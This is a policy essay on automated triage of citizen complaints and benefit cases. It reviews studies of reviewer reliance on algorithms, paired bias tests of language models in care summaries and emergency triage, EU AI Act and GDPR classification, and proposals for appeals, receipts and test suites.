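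The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or from experts.

Selective adherence can produce unequal results even when the model treats everyone alike. Suppose a model wrongly ranks 100 urgent complaints low, 50 from each of two groups. If the reviewer corrects 20 from one group and 10 from the other, 30 urgent complaints from the first group and 40 from the second are left waiting. An audit of the model alone would miss this disparity.

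In their third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that a recent scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because all the participants had lived through the scandal. Some may also have guessed why the survey mentioned a teacher's background, a hint that a clerk working through a real queue would not have.

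Evidence from people doing their own kind of work is less reassuring. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a mock system that recommended what to do. They followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations did not make them trust the system more. Officers like these would overrule software that contradicts their experience, which is useful when their experience is right. But complaint classifiers such as Amsterdam's learn from past staff decisions, so the software will often make the same mistake as the reviewer, who will see no reason to object.

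Judges depart from algorithmic advice, though unevenly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, includes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. That figure includes decisions the judges would have made anyway, so it doesn't measure how much the tool influenced them. The review also cites Stevenson and Doleac's work on sentencing, in which race, age, employment and marital status all predicted departures from the advice. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that human review is working, unless someone also checks who benefits from the overrides.

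### Wrong suggestions and ignored ones

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewers catch mistakes by setting in advance how often the software would be wrong. The participants were 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps, a federal benefit for buying food. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the benefit's rules. A control group saw only the questions, and the others also saw an answer suggested by a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent.

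| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76.3% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, but caseworkers sometimes followed wrong suggestions and ignored correct ones. On the questions they found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds, for example from 75 per cent to about 25 per cent. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right, compared with 22 per cent for the control group.

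Gosciak and colleagues call the second pattern an "AI underreliance plateau". Above about 80 per cent accuracy, improvements in the chatbot helped caseworkers less and less, perhaps because they could not tell how good it was. If this also holds for routing, a hotline like Liaoning's, which reports 95 per cent accuracy for its model, could route complaints less accurately than the model alone once operators are free to overrule it. The easy cases are more worrying, because an operator who would have sent a burst pipe straight to the water department may hesitate when the screen shows another office.

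The caseworkers were not government employees, and they advise applicants rather than decide their cases. They took a test of deliberately difficult questions, with no queue of cases waiting, and said about half of the questions reflected their everyday work. More than a third failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too, and the results were similar without them. Every question had a correct answer that two experts had confirmed. There is no such answer to whether damp in a child's bedroom should come before a broken lift, so a triage reviewer may never find out that the advice was bad.

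### Live decisions about children

Child protection hotlines are closer to a complaints office. Teachers, doctors and relatives report that a child may be in danger, and social workers, who can't visit every family, have minutes to decide which ones to see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. For randomly chosen families, the teams making the decisions could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of being taken into foster care within two years. The score drew mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new report.

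Teams with the score investigated about as many families as teams without it, but they chose better which ones to investigate. In the following months, children whose teams had the score averaged 0.15 injury-related hospital visits each, 29 per cent fewer than the 0.21 among the other children. The estimate is rough, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 6 to 51 per cent. It covers the 3,431 children referred in the first year. The researchers had not fixed that cut-off in advance, but they report that the main results hold when later referrals are included.

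The social workers consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of decisions, yet did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together the family's history, so they could focus on what the caller had reported. This illustrates the enablement thesis, because the software left the decision to frontline officials and gave them more information for making it.

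The gap in harm between disadvantaged children and others also halved, and workers investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. These findings deserve some caution, because Black children made up only 3.6 per cent of the sample (about 170), and the agency had no record of race for another 29 per cent. In the August 2025 revision, Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided, so they had to calculate how the score would have done.

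The trial differed from most complaint queues in two ways. The social workers knew what the caller had just said, which the software did not. Complaint software usually works from the message itself, so a reviewer who reads the same message adds much less unless he knows the building or phones the tenant. In the trial, a team also discussed every family, whatever its score. If a ranking determines which complaints anybody opens on a given day, the reviewer's judgement applies only to those at the top.

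The county had also trained its workers to use the score, told them what it left out and involved them in designing it. A similar tool had less effect in another large county in the western United States. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied about 130,000 observations of children in hotline reports from 2020 to 2023. Teams had one hour for up to four reports, or about 15 minutes each. On busy days the lead supervisor alone decided any reports left over. Because of a technical limitation, the score was available in morning sessions but not in the afternoon.

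Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some of the remaining cases to a less intrusive procedure. It did not change decisions about high-risk families, and the effects faded over time. Even this modest finding is shaky, because the effect on the overall investigation rate was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and in one passage they attribute it to more, not fewer, investigations of low-risk families. Mornings also differed from afternoons in who had reported the child and why, and the researchers did not know which of the earlier sessions had taken place in the morning. Still, Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool and had no obvious reason to play down the effect of such scores.

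In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps widened. Decisions moved towards the score's ranking in Northampton but not in Colorado. The decisions differed somewhat, since the Colorado teams chose whom to investigate and the Northampton supervisors chose which cases needed closer scrutiny. Officials evidently don't all respond to a risk score in the same way, so a city can't assume from any of these trials how its own reviewers will behave.

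### What an exception costs

A reviewer who disagrees with a ranking also needs an available place for the person she moves up. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) treats an official's overrides as limited. When breaking the rule would help in a case, she has to decide whether to use an override now or save it for somebody who may need it more.

In an invented case, an official has one override left and two days to go. The benefit of using it tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, or 5 on average, so she should use it today only if the benefit is more than 5. If she gets a second override, she can make an exception on both days, so any benefit today is enough to justify using one, even though the person in front of her has the same need as before.

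Pokharel and Das found this pattern in records of how scarce housing was allocated. Officials overrode the recommended allocation more often when people had just moved out and places were free, and less often when services were congested. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. The data are observational, and cases that pile up over a weekend might explain part of the Monday peak. But if complaint reviewers behave the same way, they will correct the ranking least when services are congested, such as in a cold week in January, when a mistake does the most harm.

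### The same problem from a different person

Researchers can test whether wording matters by changing one thing about a message while keeping the need constant. Few of the published tests use messages to government. In *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), software reworded citizens' messages and civil servants rated both versions. They found the reworded messages clearer, politer and slightly easier to answer, with an estimated gain in ease of 0.13 on the rating scale (plausible range 0.04 to 0.23). Rewording did not change how urgent they thought the messages were.

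This is mildly good news for people who write badly, at least when a person reads the message. It is weak evidence of how a model would treat them, since a model may depend on particular words. The civil servants also rated messages without having to choose which one to answer first, and an official with a long queue might well begin with the easy ones.

For models, the usual standard is counterfactual fairness. Applied to triage, it requires that for every possible urgency level *y*,

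P(level = *y* for the message as written) = P(level = *y* for the same message with, say, the writer's gender changed).

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied this standard to summaries. He took social workers' notes about 617 older people from a London local authority and made a copy with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four language models then summarised both versions at six lengths. The paired notes described identical needs, so a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. The table shows how often Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 used words on three subjects in their summaries.

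| Subject | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used 5 to 10 per cent more of these words for men, while Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma also described men more bluntly, and 18 of the 19 people it called "disabled" were men. In one pair, it wrote that a man had gone into hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that a woman with the same notes had "health complications". Rickman found that the models almost never invented illnesses for men, so Gemma was mostly omitting details about women.

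Rickman's study is relevant to complaint systems in which a model writes up the request before anybody ranks it, as Shanghai's tender specifies. If the write-up replaces "chest infection" with "complication", neither the ranking software nor the reviewer can give the request the right priority. But Rickman did not show the summaries to care staff, so he could not measure any effect on their decisions. The notes were also written by professionals, about people whose average age was 82. He removed notes that mentioned domestic violence because swapping the person's gender would change the situation, but a complaints office would particularly want to know how a model handles such messages.

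The finding about Gemma matters less, since it was a small model from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced it. But two models of similar size and age behaved differently on the same notes, and that probably holds for newer models too, so an office has to test the one it uses. Rickman also tested a version of BART, the model behind DWP's letter scanner. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", a sentence missing from the man's. He found too few such cases to rule out chance, and DWP uses BART for sorting rather than summarising, so this is only a reason to run the test on letters.

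### Urgency scores that change with a name

Tests of urgency judgments come from hospital emergency departments, where triage also decides who waits. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports 374,275 evaluations of five language models. For one of them, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, the researchers separated the effect of the patient's gender from the effect of the patient's name.

| What changed | Share of cases with a different urgency | Undertriage of women relative to men |
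| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5% | 0.82 |
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 |

Undertriage means rating a patient's case as less urgent than it is. Women fared worse only when the name and the gender changed together. If the ratio of 1.34 compares the two directions of change, about 6.7 patients in 100 got a less urgent score as a woman than as a man, and the reverse was true for 5.0 in 100.

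The middle row is perhaps more disturbing. Replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" gives a nurse no information about the patient, yet it changed the urgency score in nearly a fifth of cases. Some of this may be the model's ordinary variation between runs. That variation need not disadvantage any group, but a patient whose score drops by chance waits just as long as if prejudice had lowered it.

An average can also hide a very large effect on a particular problem. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three more recent models on identical neurological symptoms. The gap in urgency between men and women reached a Cohen's h above 2.2, roughly the difference between proportions of 95 per cent and 5 per cent. The models tended to attribute a woman's symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects younger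 women, and therefore treated her as less urgent. The gap disappeared at age 65, when the condition is rare.

The models were using a real statistical pattern, as a doctor might, but they favored the likelier diagnosis and neglected the more dangerous one. A housing model could make a similar mistake if it inferred from a tenant's age or address that "no heating" meant an unpaid bill instead of a broken boiler. An office that tested only overall averages could miss this, so it would need to test each type of complaint separately.

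Cities could easily adopt the methods used to test hospital triage. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) describes a test with twelve versions of each patient record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories, which can reveal an effect that appears only for a combination such as Black women. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trains a model to copy the decisions of human triage staff, then swaps the patients' gender. A city that did this with its old complaint records could learn something about its own staff's habits.

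The number of messages matters, however. With 1,000 pairs and the rates in the last row of the table, about 117 messages would change urgency, 67 to the disadvantage of women and 50 to the disadvantage of men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight. With 10,000 pairs the split would be 670 to 500, and chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. DWP receives 10,000 journal messages in a few hours.

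None of these paired tests of models varies dialect, language or spelling, and Rickman had a model correct the spelling in his notes before he began. Yet spelling is a known weakness of DWP's journal scanner. It is also easier to test than gender, because a misspelled message describes the same situation as the corrected one. An office could take messages it has already flagged as urgent, add the spelling mistakes made by people who write to it, and count how many messages are no longer flagged.

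## How European law classifies complaint triage

European law does not require most complaints offices to test their software for bias against bad spellers or any other bias. Whether an office must do so depends on how the law classifies its system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates software according to its purpose and sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data and restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own.

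Amsterdam's classifier is a good test case because the city has described it in detail and other municipalities use the same software. According to the Algorithm Register, residents can report problems with streets and parks, dangerous traffic, and nuisance from people or bars. The model does not use their phone numbers or email addresses, but some residents include personal data in the text even though the city asks them not to.

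### Is Amsterdam's classifier high-risk?

The most detailed official reading of the Act is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission took comments on it until July 2026, and the final version could differ. A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), starts with whether the software is an AI system. Amsterdam's model learned from labelled reports in much the same way as a spam filter learns from labelled emails, and the Commission's 2025 guidance treats such a filter as AI. Amsterdam could still argue that its model is not an AI system, because it uses logistic regression and the same guidance excludes some uses of that technique as basic data processing.

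Classification also depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and a system with any other purpose is not high-risk under it. Officials' involvement doesn't change the classification, so an agency can't take software that ranks benefit applications off the list by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

Two entries come close to complaint triage. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities in dispatching emergency services or triage emergency patients. The Commission takes its definition from EU telecoms law, under which an emergency communication goes to a control room that can send emergency services. Amsterdam's reporting website is not such a control room, so a resident's report of a dangerous junction there doesn't count as an emergency communication.

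Whether triage software counts as high-risk therefore depends more on who receives the message than on the danger it describes. The Commission classes a chatbot that judges the severity of messages to emergency mental health services as high-risk. Software that detects a suicide threat in a message to a benefits office, as DWP's journal scanner does in Britain, would apparently fall outside point 5(d), because a case manager is not an emergency service. The distinction works for people in danger who call the emergency number, but some write to the one official they already deal with.

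Point 5(a) covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Pavement repair is not such a benefit, so Amsterdam's classifier is outside this point too. In the Commission's examples, software that only identifies who should assess a benefit application is outside the list, but software that ranks income support applications when staff are short is high-risk, because the order affects when people get money. Software that flags applications for possible fraud is also high-risk, even if a case handler then takes over. A risk score like DUO's would probably be high-risk too.

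Complaints about a service that someone already receives are harder to classify. Suppose a city ranks repair requests from its social housing tenants, and a tenant with no heating is ranked fortieth. The city is not evaluating her eligibility or ending her tenancy, so the system seems to fall outside the high-risk list. Her lawyer could reply that the Commission counts effects on "timing or effective access", and that one of its high-risk examples allocates home-care hours among people already found eligible. The city would answer that hours of care are the benefit itself, whereas a repair is a landlord's duty, and a court could accept either argument.

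Amsterdam's classifier is not on the list because of its subject matter, and it would stay off the list even if it ranked the reports. *Multilingual Sentiment and Topic Analytics for FixMyStreet Brussels* (2026) describes a method for scoring the urgency of residents' reports in Brussels, developed from 522,132 of them. If Brussels used the scores to decide which pothole to fill first, the software would have far more influence than Amsterdam's but would still not be on the list.

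### When sorting is exempt

Recital 53 of the Act gives an AI system that "classifies incoming documents into categories" as an example of limited risk. This doesn't clear complaint triage in general, because the recital explains an exemption that matters only to systems already on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Amsterdam therefore doesn't need the exemption.

A benefits agency that sorts its post with AI might need the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act. This takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission's examples of narrow procedural tasks include sorting school applications by the level applied for and filing visa documents in fixed folders. The agency would lose the exemption if the software also scored or ranked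 documents, or labelled them "useful" or "less useful", because that would affect the assessment. Splitting the software into a sorter and a separate ranker would not avoid this, because the Commission would assess the two together if their joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals.

Sorting is harder to distinguish from ranking where each category carries a deadline, as at Beijing's hotline, because choosing the category also sets the priority. A European benefits agency with such a scheme would have a weak case for the exemption if it argued that its software only classifies and its managers set the deadlines. The Commission wants the exemption read narrowly and treats timing as part of access to a benefit.

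A listed system also loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour. Software that files "I have moved to Utrecht" under changes of address processes personal data but doesn't evaluate the writer. Software that infers from a letter that its writer is mentally ill or can't afford food does, so a scanner for vulnerable people profiles them almost by definition, even though its purpose is to help them. Profiling does not put an unlisted system on the high-risk list.

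A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A city whose software was never on the list has none of these duties. Under EU law, the public will therefore learn more about a benefits agency's filing software than about a city's urgency ranking.

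### What applies now

Providers of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, keep records of how it performs and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell people that the system helps make decisions about them.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

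| Rule | Applies from | Amsterdam's classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | May 2018 | Covered where reports contain personal data |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 | Possibly covered |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covered only if it starts answering residents |
| High-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 | Not covered |

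The second row says "possibly" because the Act exempts most open-source systems that are not high-risk, and Amsterdam released its software as open source.

Public bodies that already use a high-risk system by December 2027 get more time. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, the duties apply once the system's design changes significantly, and in any case by 2 August 2030. An agency that starts ranking benefit applications in November 2027 could do so for more than two and a half years without these duties. The amending regulation does not make clear whether regular retraining, like Amsterdam's, counts as a significant design change.

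The transparency rules were not generally postponed, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They would apply if Amsterdam automated its replies to reports that need no further action. In tests by the City of Amsterdam, residents were generally open to AI-written answers to simple reports if they could still reach a person. The Act would require the city to tell residents about the AI, but not to give them access to a person.

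The 2026 amendments also help offices that want to test for bias. Data protection law tightly restricts the use of data about ethnic origin or health, which makes it hard to check whether one group's complaints go astray more often. Organisations may now use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias in any AI system, under strict safeguards and only if other data would be inadequate. The amendments do not require such checks.

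### Can a priority score be a decision?

Software that is not high-risk can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal effect on them or affects them similarly significantly. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Triage software seems to fall outside Article 22 because an official usually acts on the complaint in the end.

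The Court of Justice made that less certain in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

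The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it if scoring did not count as a decision.

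A priority score can work in the same way. In the invented example of 1,000 heating complaints, inspectors visit 50 homes when the threshold is 0.8, and the other 950 complaints stay in the ordinary queue. Inspectors use their judgement in the 50 homes, but the score alone determines what happens to the other complaints until somebody opens them. If an elderly man among the 950 goes to hospital because of the cold, the effect on him is worse than a refused loan. European data protection authorities count decisions that affect access to health services as significant, and the cold could harm him as much as a missed appointment.

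The best argument against applying the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to a low-ranked heating complaint is that the person complaining only has to wait. He keeps his right to heating, and most delays in a complaints queue do little harm. The GDPR's own examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The triage score may also describe a boiler rather than a person, whereas SCHUFA's score predicted how a particular woman would behave. The Court's ruling in SCHUFA concerned contracts, so judges would have to extend it to public services.

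How strongly officials draw on a score is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between offices. Child protection staff in Northampton County and Colorado, for example, responded differently to their risk scores. Under the SCHUFA test, similar software could therefore count as making decisions in one office and only giving advice in another. An agency that never records when its staff depart from the ranking would struggle to prove that they do.

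Article 22 of the GDPR probably covers a priority score only if the score evaluates a person's situation and a low score can delay officials' response long enough to cause serious harm. Amsterdam's classifier meets neither condition. Even a successful claim might achieve little in the Netherlands, because Dutch law lets public bodies make automated decisions for tasks in the public interest, with safeguards, as long as the decisions don't rely on profiling.

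Dutch municipalities disagree about how much even Amsterdam's software affects people. The national register has one category for high-risk AI and another for "impactful" algorithms, which act directly on citizens or businesses, according to the *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025), a letter to parliament. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken describes a third category, for algorithms published for other reasons. Amsterdam and Enschede put the classifier in the third. Aa en Hunze, a rural municipality in the north-east, calls it impactful in the Algorithm Register's *Signals*, although its description of the software is almost identical. The register's categories don't determine how the GDPR applies, but officials who can't agree whether routing a report affects the person who sent it are unlikely to find it easier to agree whether a delay does.

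### Britain's different route

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows software to take significant decisions alone. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. A stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

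The rules still cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so DWP could argue that they don't cover a red flag in a claimant's journal. If it lost, the stricter rule would probably apply, because messages about suicide or illness contain health data. The Act also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which types of decision have a significant effect and what counts as meaningful human involvement. Ministers could therefore settle whether triage has a significant effect, whereas in the EU the courts decide.

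Britain's transparency-record duty is easier to apply to triage because nobody has to show that the tool takes a decision. Central government departments and some other national bodies must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision-making process affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. This is why DWP published records of its two scanners even though it saw no need for an appeal. But the duty comes from government policy rather than an act of Parliament, which makes it hard for a citizen to enforce. It also doesn't bind local councils, which receive most complaints about streets, rubbish and council housing.

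### Which systems the law reaches

The table applies EU law to five kinds of triage, with the strongest reason for each result under the AI Act.

| System | AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR | Best argument for the AI Act's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking emergency calls | High-risk | Depends on what the call-taker does | A mistake can kill within minutes |
| Ranking benefit applications | High-risk | Arguable | Applicants need the money and can't get it elsewhere |
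| Filing benefit documents by type | Exempt, but registered | Unlikely to apply | Nobody's case gets better or worse treatment |
| Scoring complaints about cold homes | Probably not covered | Arguable | People in immediate danger can call the emergency services |
| Sorting reports about streets | Not covered | Does not apply | Staff correct mistakes, which cost little time |

The results for street reports and emergency calls are easy to defend. If every city had to meet the high-risk duties to route reports of broken street lamps, some would go back to making residents choose from a long list, which worked worse. The result in the fourth row is the hardest to defend. A tenant who has been cold for a week is in danger but would rarely think of calling an ambulance. Her complaint is neither an emergency call nor a benefit application, but a low score could harm her as much as a mistake with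 either.

Legal tradition may explain part of this gap. Bello y Villarino, in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, argues that administrative law can adapt fairly easily to software that applies rules to individuals, by testing the system beforehand and letting people challenge its results. He expects far more difficulty with software that helps governments choose policies, because "discretion" means something different when officials decide how best to use public resources. A complaint ranking does both, because it assigns each person a place and divides up the inspectors' week. A court asked to review one tenant's place would therefore soon be reviewing the city's priorities.

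The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation from Parliament and the Council if the use falls within one of the list's eight areas and poses risks comparable to those of uses already listed. Essential public services are one of those areas. Software that decides which cold homes inspectors visit first could qualify if the Commission accepted that a long wait can harm people as much as a refusal.

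## Appeals and oversight for automated triage

A tenant who is 900th in a city's repair queue can suffer as much as someone whose application the city has refused, but she has far less to appeal against. When an agency refuses a benefit, it makes a decision on a known date, notifies the applicant and gives reasons, and the applicant will almost certainly notice the missing money. Triage mistakes lack some or all of these features.

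| | Refused benefit | Closed complaint | Wrong category | Low rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A decision with a date | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few agencies treat it as a decision | No, the rank changes as new complaints arrive |
| Notice | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | Almost never |
| Reasons | Yes | Often none | At best a probability | A comparison with everybody else's complaint |
| Someone who notices the harm | Yes | Usually | Only as a delay | Only as a delay |

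A low rank is the hardest triage decision to explain. A reviewer can tell from a student's file whether the student qualifies for a grant. But to tell whether a tenant's complaint belongs at number 900, the reviewer would have to read the complaints ranked above it, and the people who made them have no say in an appeal that could move them down. If the tenant wins, she moves up because she appealed, while the person at number 901 with the same problem does not.

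A wrong category creates a different problem, which Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes in benefits systems. When software offers a fixed set of choices, people have to guess where their information belongs. The software keeps no record of what they were trying to say, or of a question it should have included, so a reviewer who opens the file later can't see that anything is missing.

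Citron also explains why courts are bad at finding faults in software one case at a time. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone partly by weighing the procedure's cost against its benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert would charge $40,000 to find out why a model ranks reports of damp too low, and that the mistake costs each tenant $200. No judge would order the examination for one tenant. But if 2,000 tenants a year have the same problem, the examination could prevent $400,000 of harm a year. Citron wants courts to count those future benefits. Her cases concern rights such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and a place in a complaints queue probably doesn't have the same constitutional protection.

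Bovens and Zouridis had already concluded that large agencies could no longer account for their choices in each case. They looked for other ways to control system designers, as have Citron and Australia's ombudsmen, independent officials who investigate how public bodies treat people. Most of their proposals are for software that makes decisions, so they need some adapting for software that sorts cases.

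### Telling people where their complaint went

The cheapest proposal is for the office that takes in complaints to send each person a better receipt that gives the category, the responsible office and the date by which to expect an answer, and invites a reply if something is wrong. Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, has said that people are entitled to know what part automation played in decisions that materially affect them, according to iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*. A city could object that ranking a complaint isn't a decision, so the principle would cover triage only if the city chose to apply it there.

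The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* lists what a meaningful explanation includes, such as the extent of the automation, the information the system processes, how it works in lay terms, and the date and version of the technology. The version matters because a city that retrains its model every month can't work out why the model ranked a complaint low in March unless it has kept the March version.

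The tenant needs a short explanation, such as "We have filed this as damp, which we normally inspect within 30 days." A reviewer needs the score, the threshold, the model and what Citron calls an audit trail, a record of who entered which facts and which rule the system applied at each step. For complaints, the trail should also include the original message or recording, because otherwise the reviewer can't spot mistakes in the operator's summary.

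Sending receipts costs almost nothing, but somebody has to read the replies. If a city receives 1,000 complaints a day, one person in ten replies, and each reply takes three minutes to read, staff will spend five hours a day on them.

The best objection is that nearly everybody thinks their own problem is urgent, and those who write back will be the people who already complain readily. Moving them up for replying would increase their advantage. A city could reduce this effect by accepting corrections of fact but not arguments about rank. If the tenant replies that the category is wrong, or that she has a newborn, the software scores the corrected complaint by the same rules as any other. People who can't read the receipt still can't correct errors, which is a reason to send it in the language of the complaint and accept replies by phone.

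### Having another office check closures

A closed complaint is easier to appeal because a reviewer can examine the closure. Where no law provides for a review, the Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) recommends that agencies offer one by a member of staff, as well as outside routes such as the ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. A review by a colleague of the officer who closed the complaint would meet the recommendation for staff review. On India's portal, an appeal goes to a more senior officer in the same hierarchy.

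Sending an appeal to a different office would go further than the ombudsmen's guidance, but the NSW Ombudsman applies the same logic to code, preferring that the lawyers who audit a system are not the ones who helped design it. In New York, 311 could review closed cases because it takes complaints and leaves the inspections to other agencies. India's DARPG could do the same for the ministries. The reviewer would phone the complainant, ask the agency for evidence, such as a bank record of a refund, and reopen the case if the agency had none.

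Reviewing appeals would take relatively few staff. People filed about 32,000 appeals a month against India's central ministries in the first half of 2026. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 16,000 hours a month, or about 100 full-time staff, in a system with more than 109,000 grievance officers. But a disputed pension would take much longer than half an hour to review, and more people would appeal if appeals worked.

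A more serious objection is that the reviewing office can reopen a case but can't repair anything. If inspectors are overstretched, each reopened complaint takes a visit away from somebody else, and a 311 clerk can't judge whether a boiler is safe. These are good reasons not to expect too much from the proposal in technical disputes. But many of the poor closures in DARPG's samples could be spotted without expertise, such as airline refunds nobody had checked. The reviewing office would also need to have no closure target of its own.

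### Publishing the rules and consulting on them

Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to put their electronic forms, decision trees and checklists online. Citizens could then check their own cases, and interest groups could challenge an interpretation in court, as somebody did with the travel expenses rule in the Dutch grant system. Citron went further and wanted vendors to publish their source code and governments to refuse to fund systems that keep it secret. *ADM and the Machinery of Government*, a chapter that outlines a 2021 report by the NSW Ombudsman, similarly recommends a presumption in favour of publishing specifications and code, and contracts that at least let ombudsmen and courts see the code and the data.

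Citron's example from Colorado shows why a list of rules can matter. The state's benefits software asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. The records she requested did not show whether programmers or officials came up with the question. She argues that a programmer who goes beyond interpreting a policy in this way has made a new rule, and that the agency should consult the public on it as it would on any other.

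When a system ranks complaints or requests, consulting on its rules matters more than publishing them, because readers have no statute to compare the rules with. The Commonwealth Ombudsman adds that publishing the rules doesn't show whether the code applies them correctly, and recommends that policy staff try the system on test cases.

Citron proposes such tests too. Independent policy experts would write ordinary and unusual scenarios with the expected results, and the agency would run them before launch and whenever the policy changed. A city could adapt this by writing 200 invented complaints and asking residents, inspectors and council members to put them in order. They would need no statistical knowledge to decide questions such as whether a flat at 60°F with a newborn baby comes before a broken lift that a wheelchair user depends on. The city would run the complaints through each new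 version of the software and publish the cases in which the software's order differed from the agreed one.

Citron suggests that agencies may need to keep the details of their tests secret, because a vendor could otherwise write software that passes them and fails elsewhere. The city could publish half of its invented complaints and hold back the rest.

For consultation, Bovens and Zouridis suggest panels of customers, and Citron suggests boards that comment on a system's design and testing. Her model is Denver's Welfare Reform Board, which included people appointed by the mayor, businesses, service providers and welfare recipients. The main drawback would be delay. An agency can't convene a board every time it lowers a threshold during a cold week, but it could consult in advance on changes that would move, say, more than 5 per cent of inspections from one area or type of complaint to another,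 and report smaller changes afterwards. Bovens and Zouridis also wanted agencies to describe their systems, and the links between them, in their annual reports.

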